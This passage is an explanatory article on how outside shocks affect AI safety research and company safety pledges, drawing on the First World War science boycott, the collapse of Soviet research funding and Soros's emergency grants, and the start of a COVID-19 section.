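# How AI safety research and safety commitments hold up under outside shocks

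## Shocks, research programmes and safety pledges

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its developers did not intend. Progress depends on research that takes years to produce results, and on promises by AI companies to test their models and withhold any they cannot make safe. Both can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A donor may go bankrupt, an election may change a government's priorities, or a war may close a border. Economists call a sudden disruption that comes from outside the organisation it affects an exogenous shock.

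Scientists have lived through many outside shocks. The First World War set Europe's academies against each other, the end of the Soviet Union left a very large research system short of money, and COVID-19 shut laboratories around the world within weeks. AI safety is a much younger field, but it has had its own shocks since at least 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large source of grants.

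### Shocks, internal crises and slow trends

An event is exogenous for a research group or company if that group or company did not cause it and could not have prevented it. An accident in a company's own laboratory is therefore an internal crisis, as were the departures of key staff from OpenAI in 2024. Internal crises are poor evidence about resilience because they often share a cause with whatever follows them. If a badly run laboratory has an accident and then drops its safety rules, bad management may explain both.

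Growing competition does come from outside a company, but it builds over years rather than starting on a particular date, which gives the company time to adapt, for better or worse. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), safety costs the leading AI companies money that rivals can save, so when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

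Real cases mix these categories. FTX's failure was an internal crisis for FTX and an exogenous shock for the researchers who depended on its grants. A change of government can have abrupt effects even when the election date was known in advance. A shock can also give a company an occasion to do what competition was already pushing it to do, in which case the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. This problem applies to Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026, which followed both a change of government and years of increasing competition.

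### What can break, and by what route

A research programme is a line of work that needs years of steady funding, staffing and data before it produces useful results. A one-year interruption can set it back by more than a year, because measurements missed in a long data series can't be taken later, and a team whose members have left for other jobs rarely re-forms.

An institution's safety commitment is a rule it has promised to follow even when that is inconvenient, such as a laboratory's inspection schedule or a state's duties under a treaty. The institution can break the commitment openly by breaching the rule, or less visibly by rewriting the rule or leaving it in force with nobody to carry it out.

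International cooperation covers shared instruments, data, conferences and joint projects, and it needs consent on both sides. Much of it is recent in AI safety. Ten countries and the European Union back the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but it is a declaration of intent, and any of its backers can lose interest.

Shocks affect research programmes and safety pledges in roughly four ways. The most obvious is a loss of money. If a funder fails or a government cancels grants, how long the work continues depends on reserves and the number of other funders. Shocks can also remove staff, through conscription, illness, emigration or visa rules, and those staff take with them any knowledge that nobody wrote down. A loss of attention is easier to overlook, because budgets and staff lists may look unchanged while managers and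 researchers turn to the emergency and the older work stops. Finally, shocks can remove legal or political permission. Sanctions can forbid a joint project that both sides still want and can fund, and a lockdown can close a building while the university is still paying rent on it.

The routes overlap, as when a visa ban withdraws both permission and people, and each can bring gains as well as losses. A pandemic draws attention and money towards virology. A war may send scientists abroad, which benefits the laboratories that take them in. The route a shock takes matters in practice because a cash reserve does not help against a legal prohibition.

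### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, and develop ways to train, monitor and restrain them. Others study regulation and company governance. AI companies fund their own safety teams, while governments award academic grants and run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Many independent non-profits depend on a few philanthropic funders. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, spent about $73 million on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million.

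Each kind of employer therefore has its own weak point. A company team depends on the company's strategy, a state institute depends on the government of the day, and a non-profit may depend on one person's fortune and continued interest.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (21 July 2023) was the first major set of such promises that AI companies made to a government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises. They would have insiders and independent experts test systems before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy). They would also help outsiders report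 vulnerabilities, make AI-generated content recognisable, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside by splitting the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for public evidence from each of the 16 companies. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For model weight security, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

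A zero here means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may still have acted without disclosing it, as companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. The scores also don't measure how much of this the companies would have done without any pledge.

President Biden's executive order on AI had legal force, but his successor rescinded it in January 2025. The companies' promises, which had no legal force, stayed in place, but the companies had little reason to withdraw them because no one was checking compliance. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the government changed, so we cannot tell from their scores whether the companies' conduct changed afterwards.

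Ten months after the White House pledges, 16 companies went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to say how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text contains a mild escape clause, a provision that lets a party loosen or leave a commitment under stated conditions. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", so long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

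Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the other eight signatories "failed to honor their commitment". That is fair about the deadline but a little harsh on IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

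### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most advanced models and for the safeguards that the test results require. The first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a developer promising to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches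 "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

These rules have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It is harder to tell from the texts whether the rules would hold if they became expensive to follow. METR found that eight of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting development, and that all 12 include provisions for revising the framework.

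Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and the grades apply to what companies wrote rather than what they did. The wording matters more here than the scores, because vague wording may leave an outsider unable to tell whether a commitment has been broken. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as grave as pausing development. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one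 company weakened its safeguards, the standard for the rest could fall.

Meanwhile, the distinction between voluntary commitments and legal obligations has become less clear. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company still writes its own rules, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

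Governments have also continued to obtain safety pledges from AI companies. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord set no dates at first. Under a timetable that followed in December, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

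### Separating a shock's effect from everything else

A fall in research after a shock is not yet a measure of the shock's effect, because some of it might have happened anyway. Suppose that a research group loses its main funder and its yearly output drops from 10 papers to 6. The obvious estimate is a loss of 4. But a similar group that kept its funder went from 10 papers to 9 over the same period, perhaps because journals had become slower. The group that lost its funder would probably have dropped to 9 as well, so the estimated effect is

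(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3,

a loss of 3 papers.

An event that affects some people but not similar others is a natural experiment. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) recounts the best-known case, which comes from labour economics. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with those in eastern Pennsylvania and found that the rise had not reduced employment, contrary to what most economists expected.

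The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before it. The shock must also leave the spared group unaffected. If that group hires the other group's best people, its own output rises and the shock looks worse than it was. It also matters that the shock comes from outside. If the funder had left because the group's work was already declining, the comparison would count that decline as an effect of losing the money.

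Company pledges are much harder to compare than research because there is seldom an unaffected group of companies. Only about twenty signed at Seoul, they watch one another closely, and a change of government in Washington affects most of the leading ones at once. A good comparison can put a number on the damage to research, but the evidence on pledges has to come mostly from dated documents and the reasons companies gave for changing their pledges.

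## The First World War and the scientific boycott that followed

In the decades before 1914, science in Europe and North America became more international. The leading scientific nations founded the International Association of Academies in 1899, and the Royal Society in London coordinated a catalogue of nearly every scientific paper. Researchers elsewhere relied heavily on Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

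The war split this community into an Allied camp (Britain, France, later the United States, and a number of smaller countries) and a Central camp (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria). *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures one part of the break using the arrival stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Only seven large international congresses took place between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914.

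### The boycott

Scientific contact between the two sides did not resume when the war ended. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals had signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium, and one of them, the chemist Fritz Haber, went on to lead Germany's work on poison gas. Allied academies treated the manifesto as proof that German science had lost its ethical standards. They may also have acted out of self-interest. According to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013), they wanted to keep German scientists and publications from regaining their pre-war dominance.

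In July 1919 delegates from twelve Allied nations founded the International Research Council, which was to run scientific cooperation through a separate union for each discipline. Its statutes excluded the Central powers and, according to the historian Robert Fox, were not due for review until 1931. According to the historian Schroeder-Gudehus in *Vorausgeschickt*, the unions had to refuse scientists from those countries membership, guest lectures, places at congresses, publication in journals, and even the exchange of journals. According to Iaria and Waldinger's *International Knowledge Flows* (2015), an earlier version of the economists' research, neutral countries joined the council to avoid being isolated themselves.

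The boycott weakened over time. German scientists missed every international conference in 1919, about 85% of them in 1920 and about half in 1924 and 1925. The Allied majority voted down a proposal to readmit the Central countries in 1922, but relations between the governments improved, and the council dropped the exclusion in June 1926. Allied scientists had kept the rule for seven years in response to a war that lasted four. The academies that organised the boycott chose it, but it was an exogenous shock to scientists who had no say in it, such as an American biochemist who was cut off by it.

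Some exchange survived through neutral countries. Astronomers telegraphed new discoveries to one another through a bureau in Kiel, Germany, which could not stay in contact with the Allied countries once the war began. Rebsdorf describes how the astronomer Elis Strömgren proposed moving it to Denmark with himself as director. According to the historian Navarro, in *International scientific institutions between war and peace*, Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen later became the main place where physicists and mathematicians from both camps could discuss the new quantum physics.

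### What scientists stopped reading

Iaria and colleagues studied how much the break reduced the flow of knowledge and how that affected research. They collected the papers published between 1900 and 1930 in 160 leading journals of medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Most of these journals did not print an author's university, so they digitised two worldwide directories of professors, for 1900 and 1914, to identify each author's country.

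For each paper, Iaria and colleagues took the references to research from the preceding five years and calculated the shares that came from the author's own country, from foreign countries in the same camp, and from the enemy camp. An American paper with two recent American references, one British and one German would score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85% from its pre-war level. The share for foreign countries in the same camp fell by 0.07, or 50%.

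Each of those percentages divides the change in the gap between foreign and home citations by the old foreign share, so a rise in home citations makes the decline look bigger. For the most-cited 1% of research, the same calculation gives a decline of 131%, though a share by itself can't fall by more than 100%. The fall was certainly large, but these figures don't show that authors dropped 85 of every 100 enemy references.

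A fall in citations could also mean that scientists read their enemies' papers but refused to credit them. To test this, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to research published before the war, which scientists in both camps could already have read. A chemist who refused to cite German work out of spite would presumably omit a paper from 1912 as well as one from 1917. Yet citations to foreign research did not fall after 1914 for any pre-war publication year they examined. The results also barely changed when they removed chemists, whom the other camp resented most because of poison gas.

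The test is persuasive, though not quite conclusive, because a hostile author might still have felt bound to cite a famous pre-war result while skipping a recent minor one. But the library stamps show independently that recent enemy journals arrived very late, and papers from neutral countries show no comparable fall in foreign citations.

The two camps also began to work on different things. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using latent semantic analysis, a technique that learns which words tend to appear in similar contexts and so can match a title containing "manifold" with one containing "topology". Similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of values around their average). Similarity to papers from friendly foreign countries did not change significantly. This divergence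 did not necessarily harm science, since two groups pursuing separate ideas may discover more in total than two groups pursuing the same one. To find out whether it did, the economists examined what scientists produced.

### The cost of losing the frontier

Scientific output fell during the war for many reasons. Students were at the front, and some professors were working on weapons. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists who had depended on enemy research with scientists who had not, sorting them by field and country using the references in prewar papers. They paid special attention to frontier research, which they defined as the papers among the most cited in their field, counting citations up to the present day.

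For example, American biochemists lost much more of what they had been reading than American biologists did, though both groups lived through the same war. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of the biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp. The figure for biologists was 6%, because much of the best biology came from the United States and Britain.

The full analysis applies this comparison to 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, following each from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, the equation is

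output = β₁ × (enemy reliance × after 1914) + β₂ × (friendly reliance × after 1914) + scientist effect + year effect + other controls.

Enemy reliance is the share of pre-war references that went to frontier research from the other camp, and friendly reliance is the same share for foreign countries on the same side. The scientist effect accounts for some people always publishing more than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected everyone at once. β₁ then measures the change in output after 1914 associated with reliance on enemy research, compared with reliance on research from home.

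The economists measured output in four ways. They counted papers in the 160 journals. They took each Nobel Prize nominee's most-cited paper from before the last nomination as the work that had earned the nomination. To capture new concepts, they counted words that had never appeared in a paper title before, such as "isotope" and "superconductor". Finally, they searched for those new words in the text of US patents granted 15 to 30 years after each paper. For example, an American physicist used "magnetron", the name of the device that generates microwaves in a microwave oven, in a 1923 title, and the word later appeared in 997 patents.

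| Measure of output | American biochemists after 1914, relative to American biologists |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer per scientist per year, a fall of 33% |
| Nobel-nominated papers | Yearly chance lower by 0.001, about the whole of the pre-war chance |
| New scientific words | 0.07 standard deviations fewer |
| Uses of those words in later patents | 0.05 standard deviations fewer |

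Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, published 55% fewer papers than if they had relied only on frontier research from their own country. The Nobel result is based on a small group, since only 234 scientists in the sample were nominees.

Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. When Iaria and colleagues defined the frontier as the top 1% of papers, each percentage point of pre-war reliance on enemy research was associated with a fall of about 0.017 standard deviations in yearly publications. The fall was about 0.008 for the top 3% and 0.004 for the top 5%. Under the strictest controls, which allow for separate yearly changes in each field within each camp, the ratio between the top 1% and top 3% results drops from about two to one to about 1.5 to one. The order stays the same, which suggests that a small number of papers provided much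 of the value.

Scientists who had published more than the median for their field before the war also lost more output. In absolute terms, their output fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the rest. They had more to lose, however, and the less productive half lost a larger share of its pre-war output.

The war remains the main rival explanation. Iaria and colleagues found similar results after allowing for combat and deaths in each country, and after leaving out chemists. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. In the United States, which saw no fighting at home, output also declined after 1914 in the fields that had relied on research from enemy countries. With only 11 fields to compare, though, that result falls just short of statistical significance.

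Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries suffered about half the decline of those who had relied on enemy research, and their decline was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two declines was not significant either when the economists used the top 1% as the frontier. The data clearly show that losing enemy research hurt scientists, but it is less clear how much worse this was than the wartime disruption between allies.

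### How far exchange recovered after 1926

Contact itself resumed fairly quickly. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, and German scientists were absent from fewer than 15% of international conferences. Germany sent nobody to the world congresses of mathematicians in 1920 and 1924, but it sent 106 delegates to the 1928 congress in Bologna, more than any country except Italy.

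By then a number of German scientists were running a boycott of their own, and the mathematician David Hilbert had to work hard to defuse it before the Bologna congress, according to the University of Seville's *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*. The German academies turned down their invitation to join the International Research Council, but Schroeder-Gudehus describes how scientists on both sides increasingly ignored their institutions and worked together. The founders of the physics union had informally agreed to keep it dormant until Germans could join, but then could not settle which of two German societies should represent the country. After 1933 they also faced a Nazi government with no interest in internationalism. Navarro notes that German membership was still unsettled when the Second World War began.

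The evidence on citations is mixed. Iaria and Waldinger found that the extra gap in citations between the camps closed after the boycott ended, although some Allied work from its early years never reached Central scientists. The 2018 study used a different measure and found only a partial recovery. Relative to the home share, the enemy share of citations was still 0.19 below its pre-war level, compared with 0.25 below during the boycott. Paper titles took until 1930 to become as similar as they had been before the war.

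Output recovered least. In 1930, scientists who had depended on enemy research were still publishing less than before the war, relative to those who had depended on research from home. The study's data end that year, so they don't show how long the damage lasted. The economists also did not establish why it persisted. Scientists may have struggled to catch up after missing several years of a fast-moving field, or moved to other problems and stayed with them.

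### What carries over to AI safety

Most AI safety researchers can read a new paper within hours of its going online, wherever it comes from. Nothing in the field today really compares to a 500-day wait for a journal, so it would be a mistake to apply the 33% figure to a modern break in cooperation. Iaria and colleagues accept that papers have become much easier to get. They think the main difficulty now is recognising the few that matter among the millions published each year, which scientists learn to do largely through personal contact with leading researchers.

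They made this case in an article for LSE Business Review when the first Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese researchers in the United States, which they thought might affect roughly 300,000 people a year. The argument is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because the war and the boycott interrupted journals, visits and conferences together and the study can't separate their effects. If late journals did most of the harm, the internet has removed most of the danger, but a visa ban could still be harmful if scientists suffered more from not meeting. There is slight evidence that meetings mattered more, because German journals were reaching Harvard within about 100 days in the early 1920s and output still did not recover.

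Confidential test results are a closer match to the delayed journals. When a company or government body finds a dangerous ability in a model and keeps the details private, most researchers can't use the finding. Members of the network of AI safety institutes can share such findings only as long as their governments allow it. If the comparison holds, the gap between the top 1% and the top 3% would be a reason to worry most about losing the few most important results. This priority is hard to apply, because the economists identified the frontier with a century of hindsight, which nobody yet has for AI safety.

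Losing access to models or computing power is a different problem from losing access to papers. American biochemists who were cut off from German papers still had their own laboratories and could go on doing experiments. A safety researcher who loses access to an advanced model, or to the computing power needed to study one, may be unable to do the experiment at all, even if the papers are free to read. The 1914 data do not measure that kind of loss. CERN's break with Russia, which cut physicists off from a shared machine, is a closer comparison.

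## The collapse of Soviet research funding and the emergency grants

After the Soviet Union ended in 1991, its scientists were free to travel, emigrate and work with Western colleagues, whereas the First World War had cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. But the state, which had paid for nearly all Soviet research, largely stopped paying for it.

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that about 97% of the money for science came from the central budget at the end of the 1980s. The state distributed this money to institutes in block grants, so a scientist whose institute ran out of money had no other funder to apply to.

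### How far funding fell

Russia, which inherited most of Soviet science, spent 1.03% of its gross national product on civilian science in 1991, 0.54% in 1992 and 0.28% in 1998. The economy was also shrinking, and Dezhina and Graham estimate that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold from its 1990 level, and spending from all sources about threefold. *Science in the New Russia*, Graham's later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the fall in the science budget at roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The larger figure may include military research, which had received about three-quarters of Soviet research spending and lost its support early.

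Institute directors almost stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries. Even so, scientists' average pay fell to tenth among eleven branches of the economy. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli reports that some scientists earned $7 a month and others as little as 20 cents, when the average Russian wage was about $26 a month. Some received nothing for long periods.

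Most institutes stayed open. Directors rented out rooms and kept researchers on the staff list while they earned a living elsewhere. The number of research staff fell to 44% of its 1990 level by 1998, but this probably understates the loss. Anecdotal estimates suggest only about a tenth of researchers still worked full time in science and technology.

### Who left

Western governments worried most about emigration, partly because they feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills. Far more people left research but stayed in the country. Dezhina and Graham cite one estimate that, in the early 1990s, ten scientists moved to other kinds of work inside Russia for every one who went abroad. Nobody counted the emigrants reliably, and estimates for 1993 to 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000.

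*Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger, more often men, and more productive than those who stayed. Of the scientists who left in 1992 and 1993, the years of heaviest emigration, only 20% to 40% continued in science abroad.

By 1993, the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the country's basic research, had lost only 6.5% of its researchers, while industrial research had lost 31% and higher education 35%.

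### Five hundred dollars each

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union, through a new International Science Foundation. He wanted to prevent the destruction of Soviet science and hoped Western governments would follow with more money. The foundation began with emergency grants of $500 per person, about a year's salary.

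Soros wanted to pay quickly, so the foundation's board chose a rule that required no judgement of anyone's research plans. Scientists qualified if they had published three papers since 1988 in international journals or leading Soviet ones. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. Everyone who applied and met the conditions received the money. The process took four months from announcement to payment.

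More than 28,000 scientists received grants, according to the 2017 version of *Saving Soviet Science*. That number implies a total cost of about $14 million. The recipients in Russia equaled about 18% of the country's natural science researchers. The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams, choosing teams whose leaders had published in the most-cited journals.

The foundation then made larger grants. According to Webb, in *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science*, it planned to spend $45 million to $50 million on about 900 projects, after outside scientists had reviewed the proposals. Estimates of its total spending range from about $130 million (Dezhina and Graham) to more than $250 million (Ganguli). In 1995 its funding equaled 13.6% of Russia's domestic spending on basic research.

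### Comparing scientists on either side of the cutoff

Scientists who win grants usually have stronger records than those who don't, so they would probably have published more anyway. The foundation's crude rule let Ganguli avoid this problem. She describes two Moscow physicists of about the same age who each published two papers in 1992. Physicist A was eligible because she had also published one in 1988, while Physicist B, who had published one in 1987 instead, was not. Neither could have known in the 1980s that a foreign donor would later set a cutoff at 1988.

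This method, called regression discontinuity, tests for a jump in later outcomes at an arbitrary cutoff and assumes that people just above and just below it are otherwise alike. Ganguli found 543 scientists just above the cutoff and 386 just below it. Scientists in both groups had published about four papers each between 1978 and 1986, and the groups had similar fields and career lengths. Somewhat more of the eligible scientists were from Russia, 71% against 64%.

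Many eligible scientists never applied. Only 26% of those just above the line received a grant, and so did 11% of those just below it, at least according to Ganguli's data, which contain some mismatched names and missing papers. Crossing the line therefore raised the chance of a grant by only 15 percentage points. From 1994 to 1997 the group above the line averaged 1.97 papers and the group below it 1.65. If eligibility mattered only because it led to grants, the extra 15% of recipients must account for the whole difference, and the effect per grant is

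(1.97 − 1.65) / (0.26 − 0.11) ≈ 2.1 papers.

Ganguli's full estimates cover 2,602 scientists, including those further from the cutoff, and allow for trends on each side of it. She counted scientists as having stayed in science if they published at least one paper in the period.

| Outcome | Average just below the line | Estimated effect of a $500 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 more |
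| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 more |
| Stayed in science, 1994–1997 | 60% | 8 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Stayed in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | 41 points higher |

By this estimate, the grants more than doubled output, at a cost of about $100 per additional paper. That cost excludes salaries, laboratories and any later grants that also helped produce the papers.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the comparison nearly sevenfold, and with the margin of error, the 41-point effect could be anywhere from under 10 points to over 70. Ganguli also tracked scientists near the eligibility line year by year, comparing all who were eligible with all who were not, whether or not they received a grant. Eligible scientists published about 20% more per year after 1993, though this result is only weakly significant.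 She treats it as a lower bound on the grants' effect, since most eligible scientists received nothing.

She also tested a false cutoff between scientists with three papers since 1988 and those with four. Both groups were eligible, so this line should make no difference, and she found no jump there in grants or later papers. This makes it less likely that the main result comes from the way she sorted the scientists.

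The results apply to scientists near the eligibility cutoff who took the grant, mostly established researchers with modest publication records. They don't show how $500 affected leading physicists or graduate students who had not yet published three papers.

### Why so little money did so much

Scientists stay in research if the pay and the value they place on the work together outweigh their best alternative. In 1993 many in the former Soviet Union were close to leaving because their salaries no longer covered food and rent, and inflation had destroyed their savings. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant offered "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science".

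Suppose a physicist earns $200 a year at an institute and could earn $500 in trade. A $500 grant makes research the better-paid choice for that year. If the job in trade pays $5,000, the same grant would probably sway only someone who was already almost willing to stay.

Ganguli's results broadly fit this account. Outside Moscow, the grants raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1994 to 1997 by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, where living costs were higher and there were more jobs and other funders, she found no significant effect on whether scientists stayed in science. But among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, the grants reduced emigration by 32 percentage points.

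It is harder to explain why a single payment still had an effect years later. It may have carried recipients through until conditions improved, raised their standing with other funders, or encouraged them to apply for more money. Ganguli could not separate these explanations. A much newer comparison of applicants in several funding schemes, RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, found that early winners receive more money later largely because they apply more often.

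The effect of grants can be much smaller when researchers have other options. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applicants for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A standard research grant, which can support a whole laboratory, led to about one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that researchers who missed out found money elsewhere.

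AI safety researchers probably resemble the Moscow scientists more than those in poorer cities, since many could earn far more at an AI company. A few months' pay would seldom keep someone who has such an offer and wants to take it. Donors who offered replacement money after FTX failed could therefore retain fewer researchers per dollar than Soros could. But each departure may be a smaller loss to the field, because a researcher who joins a company can sometimes continue the same safety work there, while a physicist who went into trade had stopped doing physics.

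### When the money arrives late

The speed of funding may matter as much as the amount. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied American laboratories whose main NIH grant was up for renewal. They included only grants that the NIH renewed, so every laboratory eventually got its money, but in more than a fifth of cases it came over 30 days late.

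In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to have no job in the United States. The increase was 6 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Faculty were unaffected, and so were staff in laboratories with more than one of these grants. About half of those who stopped working in the United States appear to have left the country.

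Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities and laboratory heads can't effectively cover even a short funding gap. One laboratory head told them that a technician had already started another job by the time the renewal came through. Such departures help reconcile their findings with Jacob and Lefgren's, because the senior scientist finds another grant and continues to publish after the junior staff have left.

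People who left but stayed in the American workforce earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed. The study covers biomedical laboratories, and machine-learning researchers may well do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who loses funding will find a good job in industry. It also suggests that a small reserve available immediately, or a second grant, could protect junior staff better than a larger sum that arrives months later.

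### What did not recover

Soros always meant the foundation to be temporary. When he cut it back after about three years, other donors had not followed with permanent grants, according to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*. In a 1995 survey, almost a quarter of grant holders thought the foundation's programmes were preventing emigration. By 1998, nearly all of them thought it could at most delay some departures.

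The Russian government did not pay out its full science budget until 1999, when the number of researchers also began to rise slightly. Published output later grew quickly. *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science* (Moed, Markusova and Akoev, 2018) found that the number of Russian journal articles rose by 13.5% a year from 2012 to 2016 in one database and by 6.4% in the other. Much of the gap reflects differences in which journals the databases covered.

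The damage was more lasting among younger scientists. The share of Russian researchers in their thirties fell from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998. Graduate enrolment in the natural sciences grew during the decade, but *Scientific brain drain and human capital formation* (Ganguli, 2013) found that the fields and regions that lost more scientists to emigration trained fewer PhD students. This may be because supervisors were scarce, or because emigrants helped students follow them abroad.

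Mathematics had been one of the great Soviet strengths. *The Exodus Equation* (Blua, 2016) reports that more than 30 of the invited speakers at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians came from the Soviet Union. In 2010 only five speakers were affiliated with Russian universities. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers the whole Soviet Union and the second only Russia, but that difference is too small to explain much of the decline.

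In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran (2014) found that nearly 10% of active Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992 and that the effect on those who stayed varied. For every 10 percentage points of emigration among people working on the same topics, those who stayed published about 7% more papers a year, apparently because they faced less competition for posts and journal space. Losing an ordinary co-author had no consistent effect. But among the 5% of mathematicians with the strongest collaborators, output fell by 8% for every 10% of those collaborators who left. The $500 grants could help individuals stay in research, but they could not replace such collaborators once they had left.

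## COVID-19, new research projects and safety inspections

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and within weeks most universities in the United States and Europe had closed their buildings to all but essential staff. Established scientists mostly kept their salaries, unlike scientists in the former Soviet Union in 1992, but they lost access to laboratories, colleagues and often childcare. The same restrictions kept government safety inspectors out of factories.

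### Working hours recovered, but new projects did not

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports on a survey emailed to scientists in the United States and Europe on 13 April 2020. Within a week, 4,535 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, had replied in full. Their average working time had dropped by about seven hours a week. Time spent on research fell most, by 24%, while time for teaching and administration barely changed.

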